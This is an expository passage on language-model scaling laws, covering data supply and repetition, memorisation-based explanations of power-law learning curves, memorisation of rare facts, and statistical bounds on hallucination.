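*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) offers a way to interpret a gap of 0.16 nats, as part of a forecast of when AI might match human work. Suppose an ideal judge knows exactly how likely people are to write any given token and how likely the model is to write it. The judge starts at even odds that a person or the model wrote the text. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by the probability that a person would write it, divided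 by the probability that the model would.

On human text, the logarithm of that ratio averages the model's loss minus the entropy of the text, which is the loss gap. With a gap of e nats per token, the log odds grow by about e with each token. Since ln 20 is about 3, the judge reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 3/e tokens. That is 12 tokens for a gap of 0.25 and 19 for a gap of 0.16, so one sentence is often enough.

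If the model wrote the text, the odds shift toward the model at a rate that depends on an average over the model's own writing. This average is nearly equal to the one over human text when the model's probabilities are close to the human ones, so about 3/e tokens also give odds of 20 to 1 that the model wrote a text. The two averages can differ a lot if the model occasionally writes something that no person would, because a single such token can identify the text as the model's.

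Barnett and Besiroglu guess that a human expert would need between 10 and 290 times as many tokens as the ideal judge. For a gap of 0.16 nats, that is between about 190 and 5,500 tokens. If the expert needs 50 times as many tokens as the ideal judge, the gap would have to be 0.015 nats for the model to pass as human for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper. If half of that gap came from limited text, the model would need about 760 trillion training tokens under the refit and 84,000 trillion under the published fit.

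The argument assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the tested range, that evidence builds up at a steady rate through a text, and that an expert is slower than the ideal judge by a constant factor, which nobody had measured. It also assumes that a model whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a collection of computer code. If nobody can tell whether an expert or an AI wrote it, the AI can program. But an AI might also program very well in a recognisable style, so the method gives at most an upper bound on what it takes to reach human-level ability.

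The assumption that evidence accumulates steadily matters most for reasoning. In the previous section's hypothetical model, having no ability to reason raised the loss by only 0.0002 nats per token on average. If that were the model's only weakness, the ideal judge would need about 15,000 tokens to identify it. Most of those tokens would provide no evidence, but one wrong step in a calculation might be enough. A model that reasoned perfectly but used slightly too many commas could be much easier to identify.

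### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of public text useful for training. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times. If the trends of 2024 continued, developers would run out of this text between 2026 and 2032.

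This table extends both fits to that much text.

| Training tokens | Text term, published fit | Text term, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| 15 trillion | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| 300 trillion (estimated stock) | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 trillion (top of the interval) | 0.026 | 0.007 |

Under the refit, using the whole stock of 300 trillion tokens would remove about 86% of Chinchilla's text term. The remaining 0.011 nats could still come from a loss 3 nats too high on about 3.5 billion kinds of situation that each account for one token in a trillion. These figures are very rough, because the stock is 600 times as much text as the largest training runs in the fit used.

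New text won't do much to change this. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3%, while the computing power developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers who run out of new text before they run out of computing power can train on the same text again, choose their text better or generate more.

### What repetition buys

We can't use the Chinchilla formula to estimate the value of repeated data. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the formula doesn't distinguish between the number of examples a model has seen and the number of different examples available. Some repetition is normal. Chinchilla's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but only about an eighth of the available computer code.

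Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million weights on web text, going through it between 1 and 16 times. For each repeated run, they worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss in a single pass. If U is the amount of different text and R the number of passes, the value of a repeated token is

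value = (equivalent amount of fresh text − U) ÷ (R × U − U)

A value of 1 means that repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones. In the second pass, they were worth between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of repeated tokens then fell to one half after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per weight, and after about ten for models with 300. At that average value, five passes are equivalent to 3 times as much fresh text, and ten passes to 5.5 times as much. Both are less than the 6.7 times needed to halve the text term under the refit.

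Eventually, repetition does harm. A model starts to overfit, which means that it learns details of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights, on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 passes. They found that they could describe the damage by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is

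P × (R − 1) × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The damage is worse for a large model with little text, because the model has more room to store details. In their more detailed version, each extra pass also does more harm than the one before.

Larger models should therefore be trained for fewer passes over the same text. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million weights did best after about 15 passes and one with 2 billion weights after about 4. Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice with 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing power. Using the Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated text as new, they trained a model with 700 million weights for 10 passes and got a perplexity of 20.4. Using their own formula, they trained one with 2.2 billion weights for 3 passes and got 17.7.

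How developers distribute the repetition matters too. In all of Chudnovsky and colleagues' runs, 90% of the training tokens were fresh and 10% came from a pool of repeated documents. Medium-sized pools did the most damage. For a model with 344 million weights, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens that the model saw about 155 times. Its loss was no better than that of a model trained without repetition on 67% of the computing power. Across the experiments, the worst settings raised the loss by only 1 to 4%, but reducing the loss by even that much takes a lot of computing power. Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the exact percentages as rough and consider the peak in damage at a middling number of repeats more reliable.

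Better training methods can get much more out of the same text. Kim and colleagues used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling the weights towards zero. They also used larger models and averaged over many of them. With 200 million tokens, this combination did as well as the standard method would with 5.17 times as much text. That figure is the limit for unlimited computing power, but some of the gain is achievable in practice. A single small model trained to imitate eight averaged ones kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

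Xu and colleagues got a smaller gain, equivalent to about 1.3 times as much text, by also training models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. This method helped most where the next token was common but the text before it was unusual, such as text with rare names, mixed alphabets or bad web formatting. So a model can improve in unfamiliar contexts without any new text. All these pretraining experiments used models of roughly 2 billion weights or fewer, and nobody has shown that the same factors hold for the largest models.

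### Why repetition adds no new rare events

Suppose a kind of situation accounts for one token in a trillion, and that such tokens occur independently. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would contain 1.4 of them on average, and the probability that they contain none is e^−1.4, or about 25%. Going through the same text five times doesn't change this probability, but using five times as much fresh text lowers it to e^−7, or less than 0.1%. If there were a million such kinds of situation, about 250,000 would be missing from the original text, but only about 900 from the larger one.

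*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that repeated tokens can help a model memorise rare facts but are not equivalent to new, independent examples. Training on the same text five times gives the model five chances to memorise a birthday that appears once. If the text contains only 15 unusual legal disputes, the extra passes don't teach the model how a sixteenth might differ.

A second pass can be worth nearly as much as fresh text because the average loss mostly reflects common situations, and a small model evidently hasn't learned everything about them after one pass. At that stage, what the model failed to learn from its text seems to matter more than what the text left out. The value can therefore be close to 1 even if the model doesn't improve at all on situations that never appeared. As the model learns more from its text, we expect the missing situations to make up more of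 the remaining gap, though none of these studies measured that.

### Changing the mix

All the estimates so far assume that any extra text will resemble the text already used. Developers can also change what the text contains, and this has helped a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a typical model design and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of design and text. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text collections from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to a much larger scrape of the web, from which a trained classifier had picked the pages most likely to improve a model.

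At the largest amount of computing power tested, the 2025 text made training 12.0 times as efficient, so a model could reach the same test scores with a twelfth of the computing power. The newer designs made training 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from better text without changing the design.

These figures don't measure how much of the loss gap better text would close. The models had trained on different texts, so Patel and Han couldn't compare their losses and used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. They also think careful text selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. And they point out that the main benefit of newer designs may have been to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

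Changing the mix of training text can add new examples of rare situations, which repeating text can't do. A developer who knew that unusual legal disputes mattered could find another 135 case reports and add them to the 15, instead of collecting ten times as much text of every kind. This only works for situations that someone has thought of and that other people have written about. Strict filtering could make a model worse at rare situations if the classifier throws out unusual documents because they don't help with common benchmarks. It also leaves less text, and Patel and Han note that dozens of passes over a small, excellent collection give worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

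Synthetic data, meaning text generated by a model or another program, could in principle provide cases that nobody has written about. Xu and colleagues mention work from 2026 in which training on more model-written rephrasings of documents lowered the loss on real web text. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that synthetic data can widen the range of situations a model sees, but that poor generation and filtering can amplify the biases of the model that produced it. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, and they consider how far it can extend the supply of text to be a crucial open question.

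The answer probably depends on the kind of rare case. A simple program can generate billions of new sums with correct answers, so there is no shortage of text for learning addition. Rephrasing an obituary gives a model more chances to learn the birthday in it, but no generator can produce the correct birthday of someone it has no information about. Unusual legal disputes are harder to classify, because a model could invent thousands of them, but they would be good training examples only if the model already understood how such disputes tend to go.

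## Scaling laws produced by memorisation alone

The Chinchilla formula describes how loss falls as the amount of text grows, but it doesn't explain why the fall should follow a power law. One possible explanation is memorisation without any reasoning. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) shows that if a few items are common and a great many are rare, the error rate of a program that only stores examples and looks them up falls along a smooth power law.

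### Zipf's law

In a long English text, the most common word, "the", occurs about twice as often as the second most common word and three times as often as the third. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, where the most common word has rank 1. People call this Zipf's law, after the linguist George Zipf, and also use the name when frequency is proportional to some other negative power of rank.

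Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gives another way to picture the law in *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026). A word ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 is far less likely to appear than one ranked between 10 and 100, but the first range contains a hundred times as many words, so both groups make up about the same share of the text.

Real text follows the law closely, though not perfectly. In the first 20,469 words of a book, Hutter found that more than half of the different words appeared only once. An exponent of 1 would mean that frequency was exactly proportional to 1/rank. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured exponents of 0.935 for a collection of Wikipedia articles and 0.944 for one of web pages.

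### A learner that only looks things up

Hutter's learner sees a series of items, each with a label that never changes, as a person's birthday never changes. It stores every item with its label. In a test, it gives the stored label if it has seen the item before, and otherwise it gets the answer wrong. Items come up at random, and item i has probability p_i. The expected error follows in three steps:

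1. The probability that n samples don't include item i is (1 − p_i)^n.
2. The learner makes an error on item i if the item is missing from its samples and then comes up in the test. The probability of this is p_i(1 − p_i)^n.
3. Any item could come up in the test, so the expected error after n samples is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n over all items.

An item with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 37% chance of being missing after 100 samples, but only a 0.004% chance after 1,000. In general, the learner has almost certainly stored the items that are much more common than 1 in n, and very few of those that are much rarer. Its error is therefore roughly the total probability of all items rarer than 1 in n. For frequencies that follow Zipf's law with an exponent above 1, we can work this out:

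1. Let p_i = C × i^−(1+a), where a is greater than zero and C makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. An item has probability 1/n at rank k = (C × n)^(1/(1+a)).
3. The items beyond rank k have a total probability of about (C/a) × k^−a.
4. Substituting for k shows that the error is proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)).

The cut-off at rank k isn't really sharp, but that only changes the constant in front.

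When a = 1, the error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Suppose the frequencies are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which soon become nearly proportional to 1/i². The expected error is then about 0.886/√n, or 8.9% after 100 samples, 4.4% after 400 and 2.2% after 1,600. Reaching 0.1% takes about 785,000 samples. Smaller values of a put more probability on rare items, so the error falls more slowly.

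| a | The error is proportional to | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^−0.67 | 2.8 times as much |
| 1 | n^−0.50 | 4 times |
| 0.577 | n^−0.37 | 6.7 times |
| 0.1 | n^−0.09 | 2,048 times |

A pure memoriser with a = 0.577 would improve with data at the rate given by the Chinchilla refit. The formula gives an error rate and the refit gives a loss in nats, but Hutter shows that for most measures of error, the choice of measure changes only the constant.

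### What the model needs from the data

The shape of this curve comes from the rare items. If there were only 1,000 items, all equally common, the same learner's error would fall exponentially, from 37% after 1,000 samples to less than 0.005% after 10,000. If frequencies fell exponentially with rank, the error would be proportional to 1/n. Models with a fixed number of parameters also typically improve as 1/n or 1/√n. The exponents OpenAI had measured were smaller than one half, and Hutter conjectures that only data of unbounded complexity can explain them.

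Hutter also extends the model to labels that vary at random, as the next word of a text does. The learner must then keep counts and predict the average or the most common label. Its loss is the sum of an entropy floor, a term that shrinks as 1/n, and the same power law as before. So a memoriser can reproduce both the floor and the general form of the data term in the Chinchilla formula.

The items can't be words. The formula needs an exponent above 1, and Enoch and Dohmatob's measurements are slightly below it. When Hutter applied the learner to the words of the book, its error roughly followed a power law at first but then fell faster, because the book contains a limited number of different words. The items would have to be more numerous, such as facts, phrases or kinds of situation, and nobody has a list of those to count. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model",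 but believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws.

In this toy model, a learner that only memorises still produces a smooth power law in held-out loss, because held-out text repeats many of the items in the training text. The curve alone is therefore no evidence that a model reasons. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) claims more generally that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often the learner meets different situations and only secondarily on the learner. Similar curves appear outside language modelling. In aircraft manufacturing, for example, every doubling of the total number built cut the labour needed per aircraft by the same fraction.

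### The same curve from skills

The mathematics doesn't depend on what the items are, so it also can't show that language models only memorise. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply much the same argument to what they call quanta, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. They assume that a network has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law.

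Suppose the frequency of quantum i is proportional to i^−(1+a), and a network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum to learn it. With D examples, the network learns quanta up to a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). The remaining loss comes from the quanta beyond that rank, so it is proportional to D^(−a/(1+a)), as in Hutter's model. If each quantum uses the same number of weights, the loss due to the limited size of a network with N weights is proportional to N^−a.

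Under this model, a birthday and a method of addition could each be one quantum, although only the method would help with new cases. If the remaining skills were rare enough, a network that learned general skills could still show the same diminishing returns in average loss as one that only memorised.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that the mechanism works. Each input has 500 control bits, one of which is on, followed by 100 task bits. The control bit selects one of 500 subtasks, each with its own three positions among the task bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. There are about 10^30 possible strings of task bits, so the network can't store them all and has to find the three positions that matter for each subtask.

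In small networks trained on 10,000 to 5 million examples, loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, generally earlier for the common subtasks. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, roughly in line with the predicted exponent of 0.4/1.4, or 0.29. So a smooth power law can come from learning rules, at least when the data is designed that way.

The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models that differ in size but were trained on the same text, and measured the loss on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at a particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several quanta, but gradual learning without quanta would look much the same. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is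 discrete. The abrupt drops could also be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

They then looked for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model. For each of 10,000 tokens that it predicted well, they calculated the gradient, which gives the change to every weight that would most quickly reduce the loss on that token. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that the model was using the same internal parts to predict them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continued a numerical sequence, even though the numbers differed.

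The sizes of the groups fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The Pythia models' loss had suggested −1.08, which the researchers counted as rough agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Subtracting 1 from 1.24 gives an estimate of 0.24 for a, and an uncertainty of 0.2 allows anything from 0.04 to 0.44. The test isn't demanding, because that range includes both the size exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues and the 0.34 of the Chinchilla fit.

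The predicted value of −1.08 comes from fitting the Pythia losses without an entropy floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) points out that omitting the floor nearly halves the size exponent. With the floor included, the prediction would be about −1.16, which is closer to the measured value.

The model also predicts that if loss falls with size as N^−a, it should fall with data as D^(−a/(1+a)), so the data exponent should always be smaller than the size exponent. The published Chinchilla fit comes close, with a predicted data exponent of 0.25 and a fitted one of 0.28. But in the more trustworthy refit, the data exponent is slightly larger than the size exponent, as it was in Kaplan and colleagues' results. One reason may be that larger networks learn more from the same examples, an effect the model leaves out. The model also treats quanta as independent,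 although some skills presumably build on others.

### Predicting the exponent from text

Hutter and Michaud and colleagues both start from frequencies that nobody can measure directly. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, instead use two properties of text that they can estimate. The statistical connection between two tokens gets weaker as the distance n between them grows, in proportion to n^−r. The uncertainty about the next token also falls as the reader sees more of the preceding text, and the part above the floor is proportional to n^−h. The two exponents r and h determine how fast loss should fall with data:

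1. In a text of P tokens, random variation in the measured connections is about 1/√P.
2. A connection at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^−r is greater than 1/√P. The model can therefore make use of about P^(1/(2r)) preceding tokens.
3. If the model predicts nearly as well as possible from those tokens, its loss gap is proportional to that number raised to the power −h, which is P^(−h/(2r)).

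For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, r is 0.88 and h is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the values are 0.94 and 0.265, which gives an exponent of 0.141. Halving the loss gap would take about 42 times as much text for the stories and nearly 140 times as much for Wikipedia.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested these predictions by training models from scratch on different amounts of each collection. They used two versions of the GPT-2 design on both collections and a LLaMA-style design on the stories. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the margin of error, for fits to as many as the first 10 of 12 data points on the stories and all 8 on Wikipedia. They also plotted the loss separately for different amounts of preceding text. When they rescaled these curves using r and h, the curves nearly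 coincided.

This is a much harder test than matching the slope of a noisy ranking, because nobody adjusted the predicted exponent to fit the learning curve. However, the inputs partly depend on language models, because nobody can calculate the uncertainty about the next token by counting. The researchers instead estimated h from the losses of trained models. Several different designs gave consistent values, which suggests that h describes the text rather than the models. For Wikipedia, the researchers estimated r only from distances up to about 32 tokens, because the connection weakens at a different rate beyond that.

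Even with the largest training sets in these experiments, the models could use only a few tens of preceding tokens. That is enough for grammar and for connections between neighbouring sentences, but current models can take in more than 100,000 tokens, and the premises of an argument may be pages apart. The experiments don't show that the same law holds over such distances.

The theory suggests that a learning curve can rule out the crudest kind of memorisation. Cagnetta and colleagues expect step 3 to fail for n-gram models, which store tables of what followed each short sequence of words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens there are 10^40 possible sequences of ten, so a table would rarely contain the one needed. Networks that follow the predicted curve must be applying what they learned from one sequence to others like it. This could be as simple as expecting a noun after "the old", so the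 curve is evidence of generalisation but not of reasoning.

### Power laws without a long tail

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether power-law scaling requires rare items. They built a random network of 8,192 points and 53,292 links, so each point had about 13 neighbours. A program moved repeatedly from one point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and small language models learned to predict its next step. No point was much rarer than any other, and nothing in the data followed a power law, but the loss still fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. A power law fitted the results much better than an exponential curve.

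Hutter's model can partly account for this. When labels are random, it predicts a fall of 1/n even for a limited number of equally common items. The wandering program's next step is random, and Barkeshli and colleagues calculate that counting the steps would also reduce the loss gap as 1/n. Hutter's model doesn't explain why the networks had an exponent of 0.75 instead of 1. Learning this task amounts to filling in a table of probabilities, so it is another example of a power law without reasoning.

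They then made the data gradually more like real language. They generated random text in which each word depended only on the word before it, with frequencies taken from 33 million real word pairs. They then used text generated by very small language models, and finally real educational web pages. The table gives their average exponents for two-layer networks.

| What the network learned to predict | Size exponent | Data exponent |
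|---|---|---|
| Steps through a random network | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text based only on word pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer language model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer language model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Text based only on word pairs contains no facts or arguments, and a large enough table can predict it as well as anything can. Yet its data exponent of 0.55 isn't far from the 0.41 for real web pages, especially given that individual fits for the web pages typically differed from their average by about 0.09. The size exponent separates the two much better, but it hardly distinguishes real web pages from the output of a one-layer model. The experiments were all small, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that their exponents changed noticeably with the range of results included in a fit.

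In another group of theories, the power law comes from the networks themselves. The softmax function turns a network's internal scores into probabilities, which can approach certainty only if the scores keep growing. In the toy models of *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), this slows training so that loss falls as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 1/3, whether or not the data contains power laws. Halving the gap between the loss and its minimum would take eight times as much data. Preliminary comparisons with open language models and the Chinchilla fit agree with this prediction.

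*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that such exponents are the same for all texts and that changing the data changes only the constants in front. If so, the exponent would contain even less information about what a model had learned. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the different exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues reported for stories and Wikipedia, although those also come from small models. Training much larger models on texts with very different statistics would help show whether the exponent depends on the text.

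Rare items may not affect learning in the way Hutter's formula implies, even where they matter. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers artificial languages in which rules build phrases out of smaller phrases. When the frequencies of the rules follow a power law, this distribution determines the exponent of the learning curve for sorting sentences into classes, but affects only the fine details of the curve for next-token prediction.

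### Limited size and ever rarer features

Hutter's learner has unlimited storage, so it can't explain why larger networks do better. Enoch and Dohmatob study that question with a model that predicts each word from the one before it. A full table of these predictions for a vocabulary of d words needs d² entries. Their model instead gives each word a fixed random list of N numbers and learns only N × d weights, so N controls how much it can represent. They compare its squared error with that of the best full table for the same text.

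The extra error has two parts. One comes from squeezing the table into too few numbers, and more text can't remove it. The other comes from chance variation in the sample and is at most (S − N)/n of the initial error, where N is the model's size, S is the number of different words seen and n is the sample size. The smaller Wikipedia collection has 33,277 different words and about 2 million examples, so for a model with N = 1,000 the sampling part would be at most 1.6% of the initial error. If the extra error were much larger than that, almost all of it would come from the model's limited size. Once N reaches the number of different words, the model can reproduce the table exactly and both parts disappear. It may still predict new text badly, because the table comes from a limited sample.

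So limited storage can produce a scaling law by itself. Experiments on both text collections closely matched the predicted curves. The exact results depend heavily on how common the rare words are. When the Zipf exponent is below 1 and the vocabulary is very large, the error does not fall much until N is a sizeable fraction of d.

Millidge takes the broader view that the scaling laws of large models mainly reflect a supply of ever rarer features in the data. Language has themes, plots, paragraphs and sentences, and each level contains finer distinctions that are individually rarer but more numerous. On this view, a larger model learns more of the rare features, as long as the network's design and training don't limit it. Barkeshli and colleagues' random network shows that a power law can arise without such a supply of rarer features, but it doesn't show that this happens with real text.

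Millidge adds that the rare features must contain something new to learn. A collection of coins with very different biases could produce events of every degree of rarity, but a model that has learned each coin's bias can't improve any further. Synthetic data has the same risk, since the program that generates it may be much simpler than the text it produces.

Millidge's view also suggests why changing the mix of training text can help so much. In a schematic example, advanced mathematics first appears around rank 1,000,000 in ordinary web text. Filtering and synthetic data might move it up to between rank 10,000 and rank 100,000, so reaching the same mathematical ability would take a tenth to a hundredth of the resources. That would explain a rapid gain in mathematics, but the gain would not show whether the model had learned methods or stored solutions.

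### Telling a stored item from a learned rule

Hutter's learner never gets better at items it hasn't seen, so its average error falls only because fewer of the test items are new. One way to detect memorisation is therefore to plot the loss separately for held-out cases whose answers appeared in training and those whose answers didn't. The loss on birthdays missing from the training text should stay at about 5.9 nats however much other text the model is trained on, while the loss on missing sums should fall once the model has learned to add.

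The new cases have to be different enough from the old ones, because a learner that copied the answer from the most similar stored case could do well on near-duplicates without knowing any rule. Hutter suggests that exact lookup may serve as a rough model of learners that treat similar cases alike. To test addition, for example, someone could train a model only on sums of up to seven digits and then ask for sums of nine. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because the model might have learned a real method that works only for the lengths it has seen.

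Frequency in the training text is another clue to whether a model has memorised an answer. Its chance of knowing a birthday should depend on how often the text mentions that birthday, while its chance of getting a sum right should depend on how much addition it has seen overall. If it answers sums that appeared once as reliably as similar sums that appeared a thousand times, it probably isn't looking them up. Developers could also remove every document containing a particular answer and train the model again. It would no longer know the birthday but could still do the sum, though retraining a large model is too expensive to do often.

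Similar gradients aren't enough to show that a group of examples reflects a rule. A model might use the same internal parts to recall thousands of birthdays, and Michaud and colleagues' analysis could then group those birthdays together even though no rule connects them. To confirm that a rule exists, researchers would have to work out what the shared parts compute, or change them and check whether the model's answers to new cases change as the rule predicts.

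## Facts that appear once or a few times in training

The clearest case of sparse data is arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out by reasoning. If such a fact appears only once in the training text, the model has to memorise it from that mention or guess.

### Why a good learner memorises rare examples

Memorisation has a bad name in machine learning because of its link with overfitting. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that when data has a long tail, a learner that refuses to memorise rare examples pays for it in accuracy. The definition compares models trained with and without a particular example:

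memorisation = P(correct if the example was in the training data) − P(correct if it wasn't)

This is close to 1 for a birthday that a model has stored. It is about 0 for a sum if the model can add, because the model gets the sum right either way.

In Feldman's model, the data consists of many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A single example is enough to label the rest of its group correctly, but without one the learner may have to guess. Suppose a group appears only once among 50,000 training examples. It might make up about one in 50,000 of all data, in which case memorising the example will help with future cases, or it might be so rare that it hardly ever comes up again. The learner can't distinguish these possibilities from one example, so its best policy is to memorise all such examples, including the useless ones.

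Feldman's theorem gives the price of not doing so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a group, given that it appeared exactly once in training. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 groups that follow Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones from their group, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on these examples gets about 7,650 of them wrong. These mistakes add 7,650 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points, to an error rate that could have been 15%.

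Under the theorem, a learner needs to memorise only the examples whose labels it can't predict from the rest of the data. If it has found a rule that connects the examples, it doesn't need to memorise them.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, looked for the same effect in language. Measuring memorisation exactly would mean retraining a model for every example, so they estimated how much the model's prediction on an example would change if that example counted slightly less in training. Among 6,920 sentences from film reviews, the most memorised were unusual. Many praised part of a film but condemned the whole, or the reverse. Removing the most memorised 30% of sentences from the training data lowered accuracy on new reviews by 1.44 percentage points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The pattern was the same on two other language tasks.

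This fits the theory, but it isn't strong evidence for it. The differences are small, and training on sentences with mixed opinions may improve performance in general, not just on similar rare cases. The tasks also involved classifying text, which is easier than predicting the next token.

### Estimating what the text left out

Suppose a collection of text mentions facts 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those mentions are of facts that appear only once. The chance that the next mention is of a fact not in the collection is then about 2,000/10,000, or 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

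This works because a mention removed at random from the 10,000 can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its fact is absent from the remaining 9,999 only if that fact appeared once, which has a probability of exactly 20%. Having 10,000 earlier mentions instead of 9,999 hardly changes that probability, provided that new text resembles the old.

The denominator is the number of mentions, which can be far larger than the number of different facts. If the other 8,000 mentions were all about 500 famous facts, 80% of the different facts would appear only once, but the chance that the next mention is of a new fact would still be 20%.

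We can turn this into a loss. If all the mentions are of birthdays, a fifth of the birthdays in new text will be missing from the training data, and each costs about 5.9 nats. The average loss on birthdays is therefore at least about 1.2 nats, however large the model is. These 1.2 nats are part of the loss gap, and only more text can remove them. (The missing share falls along the same slow power law as the error of Hutter's memoriser.)

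### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the Good–Turing estimate to explain why language models make confident false statements, which people call hallucinations. They consider a base model that is calibrated, meaning roughly that it produces each kind of statement about as often as real text does. The argument has three steps:

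1. In new text, about 20% of the facts would be ones that the training text never mentioned.
2. A calibrated model must therefore make statements that weren't in its training text about 20% of the time.
3. It can't tell which of those statements are true, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber unseen truths. So nearly all of that 20% will be false.

Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

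rate of false statements ≥ share of mentions seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

With n = 10,000 mentions, the last term is 0.07, so the guarantee is at most 13%. The guarantee disappears for birthdays, because each true date has only 364 false alternatives, and 300/364 is 0.82. The bound suits statements about who ate what, where, when and why, which have an extremely large number of plausible false versions.

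Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version of the bound that covers answers to questions and allows the model to say "I don't know". The term for birthdays shrinks to 2/364, but the term for sample size grows to (35 + 6 ln n)/√n, where n is the number of mentions. At 10,000 mentions this is 0.90, so the bound again doesn't guarantee any errors. With a billion mentions and the same 20% seen once, it is 0.005, and a calibrated model must get about 19% of birthday questions wrong. They also proved that some calibrated models do roughly this well, so the bound can't be improved much.

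Training for low loss tends to make a model calibrated. If a model gave its more likely statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would lower its loss. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would produce no false statements, but it would predict text very badly. Better prediction therefore doesn't remove errors about rare facts, unless the improvement comes from training on text that contains the missing facts.

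The argument doesn't cover everything people call hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get sums wrong, since it can learn the rules. They also doubt that the argument explains invented references, because the title of a real article usually appears in several places, such as its author's CV and publication indexes.

Miao and Kearns tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that deliberately making a model overconfident in well-learned facts reduced its false statements. The strength of the relationship between the share of facts seen once and the rate of false statements varied a lot between models and datasets, so the share gives a lower limit on that rate, not a forecast of it.

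### Why finished models still guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but DeepSeek-V3 still answered when Kalai and colleagues asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing because of how they are scored. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examines score answers only as right or wrong. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing a birthday loses almost nine points on average.

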